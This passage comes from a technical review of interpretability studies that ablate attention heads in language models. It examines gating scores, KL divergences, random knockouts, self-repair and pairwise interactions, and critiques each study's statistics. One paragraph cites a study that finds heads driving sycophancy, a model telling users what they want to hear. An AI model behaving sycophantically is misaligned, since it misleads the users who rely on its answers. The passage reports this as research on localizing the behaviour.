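where g_h is the gate of head h, σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the logistic function, clipped so that the pull stays weak, and λ is positive for the pull toward 1 and negative for the pull toward 0. Write G⁺ and G⁻ for a head's gate in the two fits. The head's three scores are then:

- facilitation, G⁻, which is high if the gate stays open despite the pull toward 0;
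- interference, 1 − G⁺, which is high if the gate stays closed despite the pull toward 1;
- irrelevance, G⁺ × (1 − G⁻), which is high if the gate follows the pull.

A head belongs to a category if its score for that category is at least 0.5. "Irrelevant" means that the head's effect was too weak to overcome the pull, not that it lies within sampling noise. The strength of the pull therefore acts as a threshold on effect size.

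The study fitted the gates ten times, with different random seeds, for each model and task. The ranges below run over the four models.

| Task | Irrelevant, average | Facilitating, average | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 63.0% | 25.6% | 0.7% to 1.5% | 68% to 73% |
| Common sense | 64.6% | 27.4% | 3.0% to 18.7% | 57% to 75% |
| Mathematics | 39.0% | 52.6% | 18.3% to 38.3% | 74% to 81% |

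At most 1.3% of heads were interfering in all ten runs, while 84% were facilitating or interfering in at least one. The 84% figure is not good evidence that most heads matter, because each additional run gives a head another chance to be counted. If the 25.6% of heads that were facilitating in each syntax run had been picked at random, about 95% of heads would have been facilitating at least once in ten runs. The roles were more stable than that, but they still varied considerably between runs. On syntax in Llama-3.2-1B, 72.1% of heads were facilitating at least once and 57.2% were interfering at least once, so at least 29% must have been both.

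Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping circuits, each sufficient for the task. Suppose either of two heads can do the same job. The pull toward 0 closes one head's gate, and the other head then becomes essential. Which gate closes depends on the seed, so each head looks facilitating in about half the runs. But the same instability would appear if many heads had so little effect that random details of the fit decided where their gates settled. The published proportions are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. A researcher could test them by taking heads that were facilitating in a single run, keeping that run's other gates in place, and measuring how much each head contributes on new inputs.

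The paper checked its scores by opening and closing gates one after another, and log-probability changed in the predicted direction. But the check covered only the 50 highest-scoring heads in each category, so it doesn't resolve the doubt about borderline heads. The paper also reports that scores correlated at 0.99 on average between models. Models with different numbers of heads can't be matched head by head, so the correlation is presumably between cumulative distributions, and two curves that both rise from 0% to 100% correlate strongly almost regardless of their shape.

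### KL values in GPT-2 small

Bell ablated each head in five layers of GPT-2 small, one at a time, and reported the median and largest KL divergence in each layer.

| Layer | Median KL | Largest KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0014 | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 |
| 9 | 0.0019 | 0.0025 |
| 11 | 0.0017 | 0.0050 |

For small changes, KL is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A KL of 0.0014 therefore corresponds to a typical logit change of √(2 × 0.0014), or about 0.05. This is small, but similar in size to the 0.03-nat effects that a sweep with a few thousand inputs can detect.

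The values are also surprisingly even. In four of the five layers, the largest KL is at most 1.5 times the median, so the strongest head moves the logits only about 20% more than the typical one. The usual pattern is a few strong heads and many with effects near zero. The choice of layers may partly explain the difference. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* lists the five heads in GPT-2 small that attend most strongly to what followed an earlier copy of repeated text, and only one is in a layer that Bell measured.

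Bell concludes that single heads matter much less than feed-forward blocks, because the largest KL from ablating one head was about 1/24 of the KL from ablating the feed-forward block in the same layer. But a layer has twelve heads and only one feed-forward block, so ablating all twelve heads together would have been a fairer comparison.

These numbers aren't enough to determine how many heads exceed a noise floor, because KL is unsigned and the results include neither intervals nor the number of inputs. Rounding could also produce values this large. In Saha Roy's setup, rounding noise on a difference was about 0.065 nats, and logit changes of that size would produce a KL of about ½ × 0.065², or 0.002, as large as these medians. But GPT-2 small runs easily in 32-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are negligible, so rounding probably doesn't explain the values. Comparing two runs of the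 intact model would test this.

### Random knockouts in Llama

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* set five random heads of Llama-3.1-8B to zero and measured the change in accuracy on eight benchmarks. The appendix reports the mean and standard deviation but not the number of draws. The last column gives the ratio of the mean to its standard error and assumes three draws, because the paper's other experiments mostly use three seeds.

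| Benchmark | Mean change (points) | Standard deviation | Ratio, if three draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −5.99 | 5.82 | −1.8 |
| Arithmetic | +0.93 | 3.90 | 0.4 |
| MBPP (code) | −1.15 | 2.28 | −0.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | −2.68 | 1.79 | −2.6 |
| HellaSwag | −0.78 | 0.53 | −2.5 |
| BoolQ | −0.53 | 0.13 | −7.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | −2.77 | 3.49 | −1.4 |
| MMLU | −0.21 | 0.37 | −1.0 |

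On four of the eight benchmarks, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. The standard error is smaller, but with only three draws the mean would have to be more than 4.3 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, and only BoolQ would pass. The paper describes the damage as minimal, which is fair for most of the benchmarks, but a six-point loss on GSM8K would not be minimal if more draws confirmed it.

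A few draws are also a poor guide to the average because some heads have very large effects. In the same model, zeroing one second-layer head lowered the average mathematics score by 81 points and the general language score by 38. The paper found three such heads among the 1,024 and calls them universal because many tasks depend on them. These three would lower the mathematics score by about 0.8 points on average across all possible draws of five heads, but 98.5% of draws would include none of them.

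The paper also ablated all 1,024 heads one at a time on 100 GSM8K questions and compared the resulting ranking with the one from its faster method, which ablates random groups of heads and estimates each head's contribution by regression. The two methods agreed on half to two-thirds of the top two heads, but on only 20% to 27% of the top ten. Chance agreement would be about 1%, so the rankings share some signal. The paper attributes the remaining disagreement to the lower importance of the other heads, but noise would have the same effect. If an ablation changes ten answers out of 100, in either direction, the standard error of the accuracy difference is about three points, so a true loss must be about nine points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

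The faster method provides even less information about the bulk of heads. For GSM8K it used 100 random groups of about 20 heads, so each head was in about two groups, and its regression sets small coefficients to zero by design. The method is meant to find a few strong heads with fewer evaluations, and it found them with a tenth as many.

The damage from ablating random heads also varies widely between models, so a finding that it is harmless in one model may not hold in another. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) ablated random heads while models learned tasks from examples in the prompt. Average accuracy fell from 81.1% to 77.9% in Llama3-70B and from 74.8% to 73.5% in Llama2-13B. In Llama2-7B it fell from 75.1% to 48.2%, and in Gemma-2B from 66.2% to 36.5%.

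### A screen that no head passed

Qin and colleagues built a model that answers questions about space, such as how far away an object is, by scoring a list of candidate answers. Each of the 16 heads in its last attention layer scores every candidate, and the model averages the 16 scores. To remove a head, they subtracted its share of that average. This is much narrower than ordinary head ablation because it leaves the head's output to the residual stream in place.

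They decided beforehand to count a head as near zero if it met three conditions. Removing the head could not change any benchmark by more than 0.5 points, or the error in estimated lengths by more than 1%. Its removal also could not change more than 1% of predictions in any group of tasks. The head could supply at most 1% of the total response strength, a measure of how sharply its scores distinguish the candidates.

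No head met all three criteria, but the effects on the scores suggest that not every head matters. Removing a head changed average accuracy on the classification benchmarks by at most 0.05 points. The largest drop on any pointing benchmark was 0.51 points. Six removals changed the length error by more than 1%, and all six reduced it.

The third condition almost guaranteed the outcome. If all sixteen heads contributed equally, each would supply 6.25% of the response strength, and even the weakest head supplied about 2%. Every head would therefore have failed the screen even if removing it had changed no answers.

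The 16 heads also gave nearly identical scores. After subtracting each head's average score, the cosine similarity between two heads averaged 0.994 to 0.999, depending on the task. If the scores were exactly proportional, the model would choose the same candidate with only one head left. So each head contributes to the answer, but hardly any answer depends on a particular head. The study did not remove several heads together, which would have shown how far this redundancy extends.

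### Why a head can matter and show no effect alone

In the spatial model, the other heads already do the same work as the one removed. In GPT-2 small, some heads instead change what they do after an ablation. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the correct name into the answer, other heads took over part of the copying (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022).

McGrath and colleagues (2023) named this compensation the Hydra effect. They ablated whole attention layers, rather than single heads, in a 7-billion-parameter model that was recalling facts. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the answer's logit with how far the logit fell when they removed the layer. The fall was often smaller than the contribution because a later attention layer compensated. Some late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it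 less after the ablation. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the compensation cannot be a result of training with parts missing.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. With the logit of the correct token as the metric, a head's effect can be written as

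effect = direct effect − self-repair,

where the direct effect is what the head's own output adds to the logit, and self-repair is what the rest of the model restores after the ablation. Suppose that a head adds 0.10 to the logit and later components restore 0.07. The measured effect is only 0.03, so with the same spread across inputs, a researcher would need about eleven times as many inputs to detect it.

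"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, which would make the head look harmful. Part of the repair happened without other components taking over, because a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits. Removing a head's output can make the stream smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges what remains. This alone could restore up to about 30% of the direct effect.

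Averaging over inputs can also hide a head's effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured the direct effects of heads in GPT-2 small on web text. Almost all the heads in the last three layers made the prediction worse on more than a quarter of tokens. Two heads in the model made the prediction worse on most tokens, even though their direct effect was beneficial on average.

Some head effects are missed only because of the metric. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) showed models images that contradicted their general knowledge, and ablated heads that favour the answer from knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating all 21 such heads together changed the answer on many examples, but on 85.5% of those, ablating any one head alone did not. Single ablations still reduced the knowledge answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7. The paper discusses the 85.5% as compensation, but it could also occur if the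 heads' effects simply add up. If each of the 21 heads adds 0.5 to a margin of 5, removing one leaves a margin of 4.5, while removing all of them reverses the answer, even without compensation. PaliGemma 3B relied much more on one head, which accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

### What joint ablation adds

Ablating two heads together can distinguish addition from backup. For heads a and b, define the interaction as

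I(a,b) = e(a,b) − e(a) − e(b),

where e is the effect of ablating the heads in brackets. In an idealised case where the two heads together are worth one unit, the possibilities are:

| How the heads work | Effect of a alone | Effect of b alone | Effect of both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

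A sweep would miss both heads in the first row and count the same unit of damage twice in the last. The interaction should be computed for each input, as a single effect is, so that it has its own standard error.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined all 45 pairs of ten GPT-2 heads on a task where the model supplies a name. Three of the ten had almost no visible effect when ablated alone but contributed clearly in pairs. *Interpretability in the Wild* had identified two of those three as heads that copy the correct name. A sweep that ablates heads one at a time could therefore place some of the model's best-understood heads among the bulk.

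*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found something similar for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It ablated 96 heads in six layers one at a time. Ablating 26 of them did at least 1.5 times as much damage to one type of sycophancy as to the others. Pairwise tests then identified three influential heads that could stand in for one another.

Negative interactions are easier to misread. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested all 15 pairs of six heads in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. For two first-layer heads, the separate effects summed to 2.244, but ablating both together had an effect of only 0.732. The paper calls this redundancy because the joint effect is smaller than the sum, but true backups produce a joint effect larger than the sum, as in the table's first row. At least one of the two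 heads must have had an effect of 1.12 or more alone, so removing the second head undid some of the damage from removing the first. This result would fit better with heads that work as a pair and leave the stream unbalanced when only one is missing.

Ablating heads together can also hide their effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divided the heads that help a model infer a task from examples into "writers", which promote the right answer, and "cancellers", which oppose it. In a 410-million-parameter model, zeroing the writers lowered the readout by 0.248 nats (95% interval 0.175 to 0.323), and zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.288 (0.200 to 0.376). Zeroing the whole set changed it by 0.002 nats (−0.068 to 0.071). A researcher who tested only the whole set would have concluded that these heads had no effect. With mean ablation, the same set lowered the readout by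 0.172 nats, and the interval excluded zero.

Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, and a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. At one second per combination, testing all pairs would take about three hours in GPT-2 small and six days in the larger model, and testing the larger model's triples would take more than five years. More tests also require a stricter correction. For GPT-2 small, a Bonferroni cutoff rises from 3.6 standard errors for single heads to 4.6 for pairs. Testing every pair would still miss a job that any one of three heads can do, because removing two leaves the third.

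Ablating increasingly large random subsets of the bulk is a more practical test. *Thought Anchors* did a limited version of this on only 32 problems, and the accuracy loss was insignificant with 128 heads ablated, small with 256 and large with 512. This would happen if backups gradually ran out, or if every head had a small effect of its own that was too weak to detect even when 128 heads were ablated together.

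Large damage from ablating many heads together does not necessarily mean that those heads contributed to the task. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* treats the severe damage from random ablations in GPT-Neo as a caveat, because 43% of the variance in that model's residual stream lies along a single dimension, and almost any large disturbance may break the model.

### Two readings of the evidence

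Several results support the view that most heads have no measurable effect on a given task. In the gating study, nearly two-thirds of heads were irrelevant to syntax and common sense. Random ablations barely affected the largest Llama model, and Michel and colleagues removed 20% to 40% of heads without a noticeable loss. This evidence is useful for shrinking a model for one purpose, but it is weaker as evidence about single heads. None of these studies ran an equivalence test for each head, and with 100 questions scored for accuracy, a loss of several points can go undetected.

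Alternatively, most heads may have small, generic or redundant effects that larger samples or joint ablation would reveal. Saha Roy's 61% is the strongest support for this view, though it rests mostly on gradient estimates and on prompts that share one long list of codes. The even KL values in GPT-2 small and the reduced margins in Qwen-VL also fit, as do the backup heads whose effects appear only when heads are ablated in pairs. The evidence lacks a sweep of a whole model with real ablations, enough independent documents and a standard error for every head. The split-half reliabilities that Basavaraj and Kumar report are only indirect evidence of what such a sweep would find.

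The two readings conflict less than they seem to. A head that changes the logits by 0.05 on average may have no bearing on a benchmark score even if its average effect is many standard errors from zero. Differences between the studies could explain much of the remaining disagreement.

The effect of ablating a head depends on the size of the intervention and on what remains to compensate for it. Qin and colleagues removed a sixteenth of a final score, while *Borrowed Geometry* zeroed whole heads in a controller that had no later attention layers from the original model to compensate. The 32 resulting drops in success averaged 25.9 points, with a standard deviation of 20.4. With thirty episodes, chance alone would produce a spread of only about 8 points, so most of the variation between heads was real. A typical head can have a large effect when the model around it is small.

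Uniform prompts make small effects easier to detect because a head's effect varies less between inputs. If the standard deviation of the differences falls from 0.5 to 0.1 nats, a study needs only 1/25 as many inputs for the same precision. This may help explain why so many heads passed in Saha Roy's study with only 100 traces.

Sweeps that use accuracy and small samples find fewer heads with measurable effects than sweeps that use KL and large samples. One experiment could separate the effects of metric, sample size and prompt variety by sweeping the same model on uniform and varied prompts, recording accuracy, log-probability and KL on every input, and recounting the heads on subsets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 documents.
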